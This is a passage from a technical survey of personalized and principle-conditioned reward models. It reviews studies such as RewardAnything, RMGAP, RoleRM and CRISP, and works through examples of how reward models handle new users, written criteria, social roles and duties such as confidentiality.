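In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter language model a user's profile, had it write up to 64 responses, and picked the one closest to the reference text for that user. With more responses, the closest one matched the reference better. Four general reward models were poor at picking out this closest response. The best of them captured at most 23% of the possible gain, and on the three LaMP-QA datasets it did no better than taking a single response.

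The factorized ranker is a network of about 3 million parameters. It takes the language model's internal representations of the question, the profile and the response, and predicts the response's ROUGE-L score against the reference. It learns from 64 responses to each training prompt. For a new user, it needs a profile but no labelled pairs.

The ranker beat all four general reward models on all nine datasets. In six of them, every prompt comes from a different user, so the test users were absent from training. However, the reference answers for three of those six came from Personalized RewardBench and were presumably written by Gemini, in which case the ranker learned to match Gemini's version of a personalized answer.

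The comparison with personalized reward models used a different task, explaining why a product or place would suit a user. Each of the other methods received labelled pairs made from up to eight of the user's earlier interactions. The table gives the ROUGE-L score, out of 100, of the response that each method picked from 64:

| Method | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 26.9 | 19.6 | 17.4 |
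| Factorized ranker, no labelled pairs | 26.4 | 19.1 | 16.9 |
| VPL | 26.3 | 19.2 | 17.0 |
| PAL | 26.0 | 19.0 | 16.1 |
| PReF | 26.0 | 17.9 | 15.3 |
| LoRe | 25.0 | 18.0 | 15.4 |
| SynthesizeMe | 19.6 | 16.9 | 13.8 |

The ranker matched VPL without labelled pairs, and GPO scored about half a point higher. This part of the study used what the paper calls a seen-user protocol, so it isn't evidence about users absent from training.

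It may not be evidence about personalization either. When Ma, Zhang and Zhao replaced each user's fitted weights or past choices with another user's, the scores of all the trained methods changed by less than 0.1 points out of 100. They think this is because the language model had already been given the user's profile, so all 64 responses were personalized before ranking. The methods then only had to judge which response looked most like something a user would write, and information about the particular user added almost nothing.

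### Checking that a score depends on the user

The same kind of swap can test an accuracy figure. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models that read a user's past choices in the prompt, then reversed those choices to describe someone with opposite tastes. The models made the same prediction after the reversal in 86% of the cases they had originally predicted correctly.

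On UltraFeedback with two user types, including users' past choices raised training accuracy from about 49% to at least 97%, so the models did use them. But accuracy on new pairs was only 52% to 53%, so the models had probably learned shortcuts, such as identifying a user by which questions appeared in the history. The retrieved examples in Pref-LaMP may have helped in a similar way, by showing the language model how the author writes titles, whether or not it used the information about which title was preferred.

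Wang and colleagues instead turn each comparison into a temporary change to the reward model's weights, which raises scores for responses like the chosen one and lowers them for responses like the rejected one. With this method, reversing the choices changed 78% of correct predictions, and accuracy on the same two user types rose to about 75%. The users were simulated and the models had at most about a billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to real people or larger systems.

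Replacing users' profiles with strangers' profiles is an easy check that works for any conditioned reward model. If a model is 65% accurate on new users with their own profiles and 64% accurate with strangers' profiles, only about one point of its accuracy comes from using the right profile. Even that point is useful only if the responses the model selects also improve, as judged by the users or by a measure independent of the model.

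## RewardAnything: scoring by written principles absent from training

Reward models that infer a person's tastes from a few choices often use very little information about that person. Someone who knows what they want can instead write it down, for example "prefer answers a beginner can follow". A reward model that reads such a sentence, called a principle or criterion, needs no examples to adapt and, unlike SteerLM's scorer, no new output for a new attribute.

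### Reading a criterion as text

The principle goes into the model's input alongside the prompt and the response. Training covers many principles, so the model has to learn to use whichever one it receives. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, describe a simple version from Nvidia. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model reads the three texts and answers whether the response satisfies the principle. The reward is

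reward = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, the reward is 1.39. Under a different principle, the same response might get 0.3 for "yes" and 0.7 for "no", for a reward of −0.85. The Nvidia team extracted its training principles from human annotators' written feedback and kept only those on which the annotators of a response agreed. This left 1,414 distinct principles, over half of them single words such as "clarity".

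The argument for this approach is that the underlying language model may already have learned a principle that never appeared in the reward model's training. A model pretrained on millions of jokes has learned roughly what "deadpan" means, even if its reward training never included scoring deadpan answers.

### How RewardAnything learns to follow principles

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, tested this argument by keeping some principles out of training. They wrote 200 principles by hand in five categories: content, structure, tone, logic and style. They used 150 for training and the other 50 for a benchmark, RABench. The training data and the model came together as follows:

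1. Several language models answer the same prompt, each with an instruction to try to follow the principle.
2. Four large language models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) score every response from 1 to 5 for how well it follows the principle, and rank them all.
3. An algorithm looks for the longest ordering that enough of the four judges support, for instance three of them. This ordering is the basis of the answer key.
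4. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reads the principle, the prompt and all the responses at once. It writes out its reasoning, a score for each response and a ranking.
5. Reinforcement learning compares 20 such evaluations of the same example and makes the better ones more likely.

Matching the answer key accounts for 85% of an evaluation's reward, and its format accounts for the other 15%. Large mistakes lower the reward more than small ones. If three responses have true scores of 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two lowers it more than swapping the last two. The training set had about 4,000 examples, equivalent to 173,000 pairs.

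### Results on 50 new principles

For RABench, two people checked every ranking, and the researchers kept only the 1,002 that both accepted. These contain 31,806 pairs. Accuracy on them was as follows:

| Model | RABench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 71.3% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| No principles in training or testing | 67.4% |
| Imitation of the answer key instead of reinforcement learning | 62.3% |
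| Training on pairs instead of ranked lists | 73.2% |
| No written reasoning at test time | 73.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |

The version without principles is a non-personalized baseline, and it still got two-thirds of the pairs right. Responses that follow a principle well are evidently often better in general, perhaps because stronger language models wrote them. Adding the principle raises accuracy by about 14 points, a much larger gain than most systems get from using a real user's past choices.

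Imitation training made Qwen3-8B worse at applying new principles. Yu and colleagues think the model memorized its 150 training principles instead of learning to apply principles in general. Without special training, GPT-4.1 did slightly better than RewardAnything. GPT-4.1 had helped write the answer key, but so had Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored only 72.8%. The result suggests that a strong language model can already apply most principles of this kind, and that RewardAnything's training brings a small model up to that level.

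RewardAnything did less well in an outside test. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia built PrincipleBench from 487 pairs on which three human annotators agreed about a principle, such as clarity or lack of repetition. RewardAnything scored 73.5%, while a Bradley–Terry model that was not given the principle scored 89.5%.

Much of that gap has other causes. RewardAnything is far smaller, and it had to pick the right response in both orders of presentation, whereas the Bradley–Terry model scores each response separately. Order strongly affects RewardAnything's accuracy. On JudgeBench, a test of correctness, it was right 77.1% of the time when the better response came first and 65.1% when it came second. PrincipleBench also covers only qualities that nearly everyone wants. Even Nvidia's own principle-reading model, at 91.6%, beat the Bradley–Terry model by just 2 points, so the benchmark provides little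 evidence about principles that depart from ordinary good quality.

### Four ways a principle can be new

Suppose someone asks why their tomato plant's leaves are turning yellow. Response A says that the usual cause is overwatering and advises letting the soil dry out. Response B, which is three times as long, covers overwatering, a lack of nitrogen and a fungal disease, and explains how to tell them apart from the leaves. Most people would probably find B more helpful. Suppose also that training included "prefer short answers" and "prefer answers that cover several causes", but never both at once.

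| What is new | Principle | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Reward answers that waste no words." | A |
| Combination | "Cover as many causes as possible; use brevity only to break ties." | B |
| Criterion | "Prefer the answer that asks the reader to do less." | A |
| Reversal of the usual preference | "We are collecting poor advice. Prefer the less helpful answer." | A |

A model that ignores the principle and always picks the more helpful response gets only the combination right. RABench mostly covers new wordings, new combinations, and new criteria from familiar categories. The same team wrote all 200 principles and reports no measure of how closely the 50 test principles resemble the training ones. RABench has no set of principles that deliberately reverse the usual preference.

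### New wording

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how small changes in phrasing affect RewardAnything. Zhou and Li (2026) studied this in *RMGAP* for 24 other reward models and language model judges. They had language models write four responses to each of 1,097 prompts, in styles that varied in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. They then replaced each original prompt with four new ones, each describing a situation that only one of the responses suits. For a question about armed robbery, one new prompt is from someone preparing legal documents and another is from someone planning a safety workshop for teenagers. Each new prompt has two paraphrases.

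Each response is the right answer to one of the four prompts, so a model that ranks the responses the same way every time gets 50% of pairs right and picks the best of the four 25% of the time. The highest scores were 70.0% on pairs and 49.3% on picking the best of four, from two different models. Current reward models do adjust their scores to the situation, but even the best one picks the wrong response from four about half the time.

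The model with the highest pairwise accuracy, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, gave the same ranking for all three phrasings 58% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model that ranked all four responses at once, was about as accurate but gave the same ranking only 16% of the time. The measure is strict because even two poor responses trading places counts as a change. RMGAP also puts the preference in the prompt instead of in a separate principle, covers only style, and uses only text written by language models. Still, RewardAnything may be similarly inconsistent, since it also ranks whole lists.

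A judge's scores can change even when the rubric's meaning stays the same. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes a test that reversed the numbering of a rubric's levels but kept each level's description, so that 1 became the best score instead of the worst. After the researchers converted the scores back, agreement with the original scores did not improve in any of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and it often fell by more than chance would explain.

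### New combinations

A principle that combines criteria has to specify what to do when they conflict. Yu and colleagues tried several principles on the hard part of RM-Bench, where a short correct response is paired with a longer, well-formatted wrong one. RewardAnything reached 82.5% when the principle covered only accuracy and 81.6% when length was used only to break ties. It did notably worse when the principle gave length and accuracy equal weight. Asking for "accurate and detailed" answers could work less well than the vague principle "Good responses are preferred".

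If a principle doesn't rank its criteria, a judge model will often rank them anyway. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), six open models handled every case in which one response was at least as good on all criteria, but they also picked a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 cases where the criteria conflicted and the rubric supported neither response. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a judge's verdict on one criterion changes with the other criteria in the same prompt.

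RewardAnything can score a new combination of criteria well enough to train a language model when the priorities are clear. Yu and colleagues wrote a principle outside their original 200, under which a model should refuse harmful requests, refuse fewer harmless ones, and refuse gently while offering alternatives. They trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 prompts with RewardAnything's scores as the only reward. The trained model refused slightly fewer harmless requests than the original, and GPT-4.1 judged its answers better overall.

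### Criteria that reverse a preference

About a year before RewardAnything, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, built a dataset in which each prompt has two responses and two criteria, and the better response depends on the criterion. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one criterion is whether the response includes nutritional and historical facts, and the other is whether it covers the economic impact. A model that ignores the criterion scores about 50%.

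GPT-4 Turbo scored 90.1% with the criteria, and an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model scored 86.7%. After training on about 10,000 such pairs, along with ordinary preference data, the Mistral model reached 98.5% on prompts absent from training. When a short description of the user's situation replaced the criterion, training raised its accuracy from 74.9% to 96.2%. It also improved from 67.9% to 78.7% on a dataset that another team had made. This result is better evidence of generalization, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote both the training and test criteria in the original dataset.

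Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that these reversals are fairly easy. A model can often match the topic of the criterion to the topic of the response, and because both responses are reasonable, it never has to prefer a bad one. To test that harder case, they took real comparisons from Chatbot Arena and added an instruction to rate bad responses higher. The table shows how often each model agreed with the users' original choices. The last column shows what that figure would be if the instruction had reversed all of the model's judgements.

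| Model | No criterion | "Prefer bad responses" | Every judgement reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM, 13B | 77.1% | 71.9% | 22.9% |
| Mistral reward model, 7B | 77.6% | 64.8% | 22.4% |
| The same model after training on reversals | 77.2% | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% | 39.3% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 77.8% | 35.2% | 22.2% |

UltraRM mostly kept rewarding good responses. Training on reversals only about half corrected this in the Mistral model, even though that model was nearly perfect at choosing between two good responses. It did better on a second set of comparisons, where its agreement fell from 91.3% to 29.3%.

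Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed individual criteria in HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by clinicians. The response stayed the same, so they expected the verdict to flip every time. Their judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, flipped only 16.8% of its verdicts on one model's responses and 32.2% on another's. In most of the remaining cases, it marked the response as failing both the criterion and its opposite.

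That isn't always a mistake, since a response that never mentions a drug fails both "recommends the drug" and "advises against the drug". The judge was also weak in general. When the researchers kept the criterion but replaced a response meant to satisfy it with one meant to violate it, the verdict changed as expected in only 37.7% of cases. A preference for general quality therefore can't fully explain the low flip rates.

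Models that read examples instead of a written criterion have similar trouble. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues found that reversing a user's past choices left most predictions unchanged, and that simple changes to the prompt made no improvement.

These results support text conditioning for criteria that choose between two decent responses, even if the exact criterion is new. The objection that models fall back on general quality is well founded for small reward models, whose training rewarded that quality on nearly every example. It is weaker for large general-purpose models, since the two largest in the table followed most of the reversal without special training. A developer with an unusual criterion can use the swap check for user profiles here too, by also scoring the responses under the opposite criterion and seeing whether the ranking changes.

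### Who supplies the criterion

A model could also write its own criteria, which would save the user the trouble. Pitis and colleagues show why this adds a second source of error. Let Δ be the true difference in value between two responses under the criterion the user has in mind, c. Let Δ̂(c) be the model's estimate when it receives that criterion, and Δ̂(ĉ) its estimate under a guessed criterion, ĉ. Then

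|Δ − Δ̂(ĉ)| ≤ |Δ − Δ̂(c)| + |Δ̂(c) − Δ̂(ĉ)|

The first term on the right is the error in applying the correct criterion, and the second is the error from guessing the wrong one. Suppose the true difference is 2, and the model estimates 1.5 with the correct criterion but −1 with its own guess. The two terms are then 0.5 and 2.5. Most of the error comes from the guess, so better scoring could reduce it only slightly.

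In an experiment at DeepSeek, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how the source of the principles affects scoring (*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*). Two language models scored responses with no principles, with principles they had written themselves, and with filtered principles written by GPT-4o. For the filtered set, GPT-4o wrote principles and scored the responses with them four times per question, and the researchers kept the principles that had led to the correct choice.

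| Model and test | No principles | Its own principles | Filtered principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, difficult chat comparisons | 76.1% | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o, following precise instructions | 56.0% | 55.6% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B, difficult chat comparisons | 59.1% | 64.0% | 68.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B, following precise instructions | 56.1% | 55.8% | 57.3% |

Self-written principles helped in only one of the four cases, perhaps because writing them made the weaker model reason more about the comparison. Filtered principles helped in all four, but the filter relied on the correct answers to the test questions, which are unavailable for new questions. These gains are therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a working system would achieve. Gemma also had the benefit of principles from a stronger model.

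Liu and colleagues then trained a model to write better principles, giving it a reward of 1 when its scores ranked the correct response first and −1 otherwise. This can teach a model which criteria usually explain the choices in its training data, but not that a particular operator wants something else. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia point out that users of such a model cannot substitute their own criteria.

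Seo and Lee's judges were also far better at applying a correct checklist than at identifying one. If the person who wants the scores can say what they are looking for, asking them will probably work better than having the model infer it.

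## Social roles: direct tests and what the results for users predict

A request to score responses "as this patient's doctor" is also a written criterion, but it leaves most of its content unstated. Most people expect a doctor to keep secrets and give bad news plainly, for example, but the request includes neither. *AROMA* (2026), a paper on AI support for mental well-being, draws on role theory, the study of such expectations. It distinguishes the prescribed role, what people expect of someone in a position, from the enacted role, what that person does. A system prompt that begins "You are a tutor" prescribes a role, and a reward model for roles would have to score how well a response enacts it.

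No published experiment appears to leave a whole profession or relationship out of a reward model's training and then test the model on it. The closest evidence concerns fictional characters, countries and cultures.

### RoleRMBench and RoleRM

*RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for reward models that judge role play. Each item has a character profile (one begins "You are Harry Potter"), a conversation and two candidate replies. The seven tasks are storytelling, scene changes, role consistency, following instructions in character, safety, coherence over many turns, and attractiveness (keeping the user interested).

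The conversations come from four existing role-play collections, which draw largely on novels and scripts. The better reply is generally based on the character's original line, which a language model reworded so that its style wouldn't reveal it as the original. Three annotators then judged every pair and kept it only if one reply was better in at least one respect and worse in none. Of 1,000 pairs tracked through the process, 172 were kept.

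RoleRM is an ordinary Bradley–Terry model built on Llama 3.1 8B, with the profile in its input. Annotators ranked five replies at each turn in about 35,000 conversations, which yielded some 205,000 training pairs after filtering. Ding and colleagues added more role-play data and general preference data. The table shows pairwise accuracy:

| Model | All seven tasks | Role consistency | Storytelling | Safety |
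|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoleRM | 88.3% | 80.3% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
| InternLM2 20B | 70.6% | 67.6% | 70.4% | 66.1% |
| Skywork V2 8B | 70.1% | 67.6% | 64.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 66.9% | 66.7% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5 | 67.6% | 66.2% | 69.4% | 60.2% |
| CharacterRM, an earlier role-play model | 61.1% | 56.3% | 59.3% | 52.5% |
| OffsetBias 8B | 47.2% | 39.4% | 44.4% | 69.5% |

RoleRM leads the next best model by 17.7 points (the paper's "over 24%" is the relative improvement). Judging from the percentages, each task has only 50 to 71 pairs, so a score on one task is uncertain by roughly ten points either way, but the overall lead is too large to be due to chance.

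RoleRM scores lowest on role consistency, the task that depends most directly on the profile, and also gains least over InternLM2 there. Much of what the annotators rewarded on the other tasks, such as coherence and a lively plot, improves a reply for almost any character. Ding and colleagues didn't test RoleRM with the profile removed or with another character's profile, so it is unclear how much of the 88.3% depends on the profile.

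It is also unclear how many test characters were new to RoleRM. Ding and colleagues describe its training data as "strictly disjoint" from the benchmark, but some of that data came from the same four collections, and they don't report separating it by character. A character with hundreds of lines in a novel could therefore appear in both training and test pairs. RoleRM's 88.3% is best read as its score on new conversations with an unknown mix of familiar and unfamiliar characters. An appendix does use held-out characters, but there GPT-4o grades dialogues written by 13 language models, and no reward model is tested.

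Rewording the original lines cut disagreement among human annotators from 14.2% to 2.8%, so the style of those lines no longer misled people. A reward model trained on pairs from the same collections might still detect traces of the original lines and use them as another shortcut.

### Tests that leave characters out

Two studies tested unfamiliar characters, but both measured generators, not reward models. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to speak as film characters based on a video clip. For one test, it kept some films and all their characters out of training. GPT-5-mini graded the replies out of 100 for how well they used what the clip showed, fit the character in that situation, and read as natural conversation.

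| | Main test | Held-out films |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, average of three grades | 73.1 | 72.7 |
| Same model before training | 69.2 | 69.4 |
| Trained model, fit with the character | 70.4 | 67.1 |
| Same model before training | 65.1 | 62.1 |

The trained model's grade for character fit fell by 3.3 points on the held-out films, but the untrained model's fell by almost as much, so the held-out films were probably harder. Training improved the grade by 5.3 points on the main test and 5.1 on the held-out films, which means nearly all of its benefit carried over. This is encouraging but comes from a single training run. The films are also internationally famous, so the underlying language model's pretraining data probably included text about their characters.

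Li, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory*, separated three ways in which a role-play conversation can differ from training. They trained generators on English-language user profiles, real-world characters and short dialogues. They then tested users from five other language backgrounds, fictional characters, and longer or reworded dialogues. The greater the difference from training, the more performance fell. Their upper bound on the loss includes the sum

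√D(user) + √D(character) + √D(dialogue)

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far the test distribution is from the training one. The square roots make even small changes count, since a divergence of 0.01 adds 0.1 to the sum and one of 0.04 adds only twice as much.

Estimated risk was highest when the user changed, especially for Chinese users. These users also brought a new language and culture, so the result doesn't mean that a new person is generally harder to serve than a new character. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that their bound is loose. Reinforcement learning was the only training method that reduced the estimated risk in most cases, while training on reasoning written by a stronger model led to worse performance than plain fine-tuning did.

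Playing a character is a different task from meeting a role's obligations. A chatbot playing a brilliant, callous surgeon in a story should be callous, but one acting as somebody's doctor shouldn't be, and it has to keep the patient's secrets whatever personality it adopts. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) found that most models could adopt an assigned role's register and hold it over several turns, but were less reliable at expressing the role's particular perspective.

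Rewards can widen that gap. In *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained role-playing models on scores from a language model judge. They noticed that the models kept producing stock gestures and phrases that would suit many characters, even as their rewards rose. With structured reasoning and ordinary reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score across four qualities rose from 41.3 to 45.8, but its score for fidelity to the character fell from 37.4 to 34.5. A smaller Qwen model also lost fidelity, while a Llama model gained it.

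Their remedy compares the model's uncertainty about each token with and without the profile. Tokens affected by the profile get more weight when a response scores well and less when it scores badly. This restored the larger Qwen model's fidelity to 37.5 and raised its average to 47.7.

*One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) did hold out occupations, in an experiment with game characters. A single controller learned to act out 240 written personas and then received 60 more with occupations absent from training. A classifier matched the resulting behaviour to the right persona far more often than the 1.7% expected by chance, with accuracies such as 17% and 28% in some of the tests. This shows that personas with unseen occupations produced distinguishable behaviour, but not that the behaviour suited the occupation.

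### Countries, cultures and professions

Reward models for particular countries offer a more direct comparison, since a culture, like a role, carries shared expectations. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate model fine-tuned for each of seven countries in PRISM and tested on new participants from the same country. Fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 58.6% to 62.1%, and the paper's method, which selects and weights the training pairs, reached 63.4%.

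The results were much worse on pairs where the preferences of a country's participants contradicted the original reward model. After ordinary fine-tuning, the country's model matched its participants' preferences on only 27% of these pairs. Training only on such pairs raised this to 63% but lowered accuracy on all pairs to 47%. Oh and colleagues suspect that some of the contradictions are mistakes or outlying views, so they give strong ones less weight. Still, the 27% figure suggests that most of the benefit of ordinary fine-tuning came from pairs where the original model was already nearly right.

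In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained one reward model for 19 cultures. They turned 1,629 cultural norms into everyday situations that don't state the norm. In one, colleagues give a departing employee in Germany a present. The appropriate reply is to open it in front of them, and the reply that breaks the norm is to thank everyone warmly but save it for later. General reward models could usually tell an appropriate reply from a vague one, but they were much less reliable at rejecting a polite reply that broke the norm.

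The 4-billion-parameter version of CRISP also chose better replies than random selection did on CultureForest, an outside benchmark. Its choice from 16 candidates scored 60.2, compared with 56.9 for a random choice, and all seven general reward models scored slightly below random. But Yuan and colleagues restricted that benchmark to cultures in the training data, and their own test covers the same 19 cultures, so neither result is evidence about an unseen culture.

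A reward model that writes its own criteria might generalize further. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) presents Think-as-Locals, which writes out cultural criteria before it judges and is rewarded in training for appropriate criteria as well as correct choices. Think-as-Locals improved on its base model by over 10% on average.

*PersonaFeedback* (2025) comes close to the right design for testing professions. It has 1,500 written personas for training and another 200 for testing, with occupations from broad fields such as healthcare and education. The test personas are new, but they describe users, and a good answer for a user who is a doctor differs from a good answer written by a doctor.

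A reward model that wasn't trained on a profession may rely on stereotypes about it. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that leading reward models avoid racial and religious stereotypes but prefer occupational ones, and that a model's benchmark rank doesn't predict this. Profession can also affect language models' evaluations more than people's. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), people's evaluations of a person in a scenario hardly depended on whether the scenario involved a butcher, a firefighter or a construction worker, but the profession accounted for about 66% of the variation in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's evaluations and 23% in GPT-4o's.

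### How far a role resembles a user

There is so little direct evidence about unseen roles that predictions about them have to be based on the results for users. The rest of this section is inference that no experiment has yet tested.

A role, like a user, changes how much each criterion counts. When someone asks why their program crashes, a tutor should put more weight on helping them find the mistake and a colleague more on fixing it quickly. If the training roles together covered both criteria, a new role may need only a new set of weights. RFM performed well in the equivalent case with simulated users.

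An operator who sets up a new role usually supplies a description but no choices. Without them, VPL, PAL, LoRe, PReF and RFM would have to treat a doctor and a football coach alike.

Descriptions also tend to be abstract. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 PRISM participants called important with how they rated responses. People who said that a quality mattered to them tended to prefer the models that other participants saw as having more of it. But when the quality was measured in the text of each response, they showed no preference for the responses with more of it. Specific requests were more informative, since participants who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in later ratings. Personal information of any kind improved predictions of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the participants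 as a whole improved them by 1.11.

For roles, this suggests that a general instruction such as "be a caring, professional doctor" will help a reward model less than a specific one such as "don't tell relatives what the patient said". The comparison between roles and users isn't perfect, because a language model can draw on what it has read about doctors when it sees the role's name, but has little similar knowledge to draw on when it sees a stranger's priorities.

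A role's standard also isn't one person's taste, which is partly an advantage. A PRISM participant supplies only a few choices, but a developer can ask fifty doctors and patients to label comparisons for the same role. The ten or so comparisons that RFM needed for a new user would be easy to collect for a role. A developer who can describe a role can usually collect some examples before launch, and so often doesn't have to rely on zero-shot scoring.

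The difficulty is deciding whose labels to use. Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy in which the rules for sharing information depend on the social setting and people's roles in it, such as doctor or teacher. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers apply this theory to language models, discusses earlier work that used laws or crowdsourced preferences in place of those rules. A crowd's preferences may differ from the requirements of a role. For example, a worried parent might prefer a teacher who reveals another pupil's marks, but the teacher should still refuse.

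People may also disagree about the standard for a role. Suppose doctors mostly think a doctor should state a poor prognosis directly, while patients mostly want to be asked first how much they wish to know. A reward model conditioned only on "doctor" would average the two groups' views, just as an unconditioned model averages users' preferences. It would need another input indicating whose view applies. Li and colleagues' bound would not cover this case, because it assumes that the same input calls for the same reply in training and in use.

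### A duty that no training role had

Suppose a reward model has three possible features: warmth, candour and confidentiality. The training roles are a film critic, a cook and a travel guide, and none of them puts any weight on confidentiality. The new role is a doctor, whose weights should be 0.4, 0.6 and 1. A patient's sister asks about the patient's test results. Response A kindly and frankly tells her the results. Response B politely declines and suggests she ask the patient.

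| | Warmth | Candour | Confidentiality | True score | Score without confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's weights | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | | |
| Response A | 0.9 | 0.7 | −1 | −0.22 | 0.78 |
| Response B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

With all three features, B wins by 1.72 points, and the Bradley–Terry rule gives it an 85% chance of being the right choice. A model with features for only warmth and candour picks A, even if its weights for both are right. It has no confidentiality feature because detecting a broken confidence never helped it predict a choice in training, which is the user-diversity condition applied to roles.

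Adaptation examples can't add the missing feature, because they change only the weights. In LoRe, where weights can't be negative, no number of examples would make B score higher than A, since A is higher on both remaining features. PReF and RFM allow negative weights, so they can fit the choice of B, but only by learning something false about doctors. For example, weights of −0.5 on warmth and 0.6 on candour give A a score of −0.03 and B a score of 0.05.

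The error then shows up in other comparisons. Take two replies that both keep the secret and are equally candid (0.5), one with a warmth of 0.9 and the other 0.3. Under the doctor's true weights, the warmer reply scores higher, 1.66 to 1.42. The adapted model scores them −0.15 and 0.15, so it ranks the colder one higher. If the developer adds this pair to the examples, the weight on warmth has to become positive again. B can then beat A only if candour counts against a response, so each new example moves the error without removing it.

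One remedy is to include some training roles that carry the missing duty. Examples involving lawyers or priests, as well as doctors, would teach the model to notice a breach of confidentiality. A result for generators suggests that this may not need much data. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, Inan and colleagues, 2025) used only about 700 synthetic examples, with varied settings and disclosure rules, and substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure in models of several sizes and families.

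A reward model that receives the role as text may already have the concept of medical confidentiality, even if reward training never used it, because its underlying language model was trained on a great deal of text about the subject. RewardAnything's results on unseen principles support this for explicitly stated criteria. It is less certain that the word "doctor" alone will make the score reflect the duty of confidentiality, especially when the response that breaks it is warmer and more informative. General reward models made a similar mistake in CRISP's example of the farewell present.

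### Two roles at once

People often hold more than one role, and no training set can cover every pair. With 65 roles, there are 2,080 pairs. One shortcut is to average the two roles' weights, which works when each role just adds its own concerns. If a tutor's weights are 0.8 for warmth, 0.4 for candour and 0 for confidentiality, averaging gives a doctor who teaches medical students weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. Response B still scores higher than A, at 1.05 to 0.39.

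Even here, averaging can weaken a duty too much. The doctor's weight on confidentiality was 2.5 times the weight on warmth, but after averaging it is slightly smaller than the weight on warmth. A curt reply that keeps the secret might score −0.3 for warmth, 0.1 for candour and 1 for confidentiality. Under the doctor's own weights, its total is 0.94, against −0.22 for A. The averaged weights put A ahead, by 0.39 to 0.37, even though a doctor who also teaches owes patients just as much confidentiality. A duty like this works better as a requirement for every acceptable response than as a quantity to trade off.

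Averaging fails altogether when a combination creates a duty that neither role has. A doctor normally treats the patient who asks, and a brother normally helps when his sister is ill. A doctor whose sister is ill should usually send her to a colleague, except in an emergency or for something minor. If neither role puts weight on "refers the case to someone else", any average of the two puts no weight on it. The correct weights would need an extra term:

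w(doctor and brother) = ½ w(doctor) + ½ w(brother) + w(interaction)

Separate examples of doctors and brothers contain no information about the last term. The model needs either examples of the combination or a language model that has learned the rule from text. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that a personal relationship can also override the general norms for what people may say to each other, so a remark that would be rude from a doctor to a stranger may be fine between siblings.

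Language models have trouble even when combining roles creates a conflict but no new duty. *RoleConflictBench* (Shin, Song et al., 2025) contains 13,914 short stories in which a narrator has to choose between two of 65 roles, such as parent and researcher. Each role's situation has one of three levels of urgency, and the narrator should choose the more urgent one. People agreed with the urgency labels in 98% of a sample. The ten language models tested mostly followed fixed priorities among roles instead of urgency. GPT-4.1, for example, strongly favoured occupations over family, religion and friendship.

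The benchmark gives a score of 0 to a model that always follows urgency and splits ties evenly, and 50 to one that chooses at random. The ten models scored from 72 to 86, which Shin and colleagues describe as worse than random. This description is slightly unfair, because a model that always follows urgency but breaks every tie in favour of the same role would score 25. Subtracting those 25 points leaves 47 to 61, still about as bad as random choice. The benchmark tested models that give advice rather than reward models that score it, but reward models usually start from similar language models and may inherit the same priorities.

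### What each method should do with a new role

The table gives the prediction for each kind of conditioning.

| Conditioning | New role that reweights familiar criteria | New role with a new duty |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute targets (SteerLM) | Works if someone translates the role into levels | Fails, because no attribute covers the duty |
| Inferred vector (VPL, SPL) | Needs choices, then treats the role like the nearest training role | Confidently applies the wrong role |
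| Prototypes, or features with non-negative weights (PAL, LoRe) | Needs choices, then works within the range of the training roles | Can't represent the duty |
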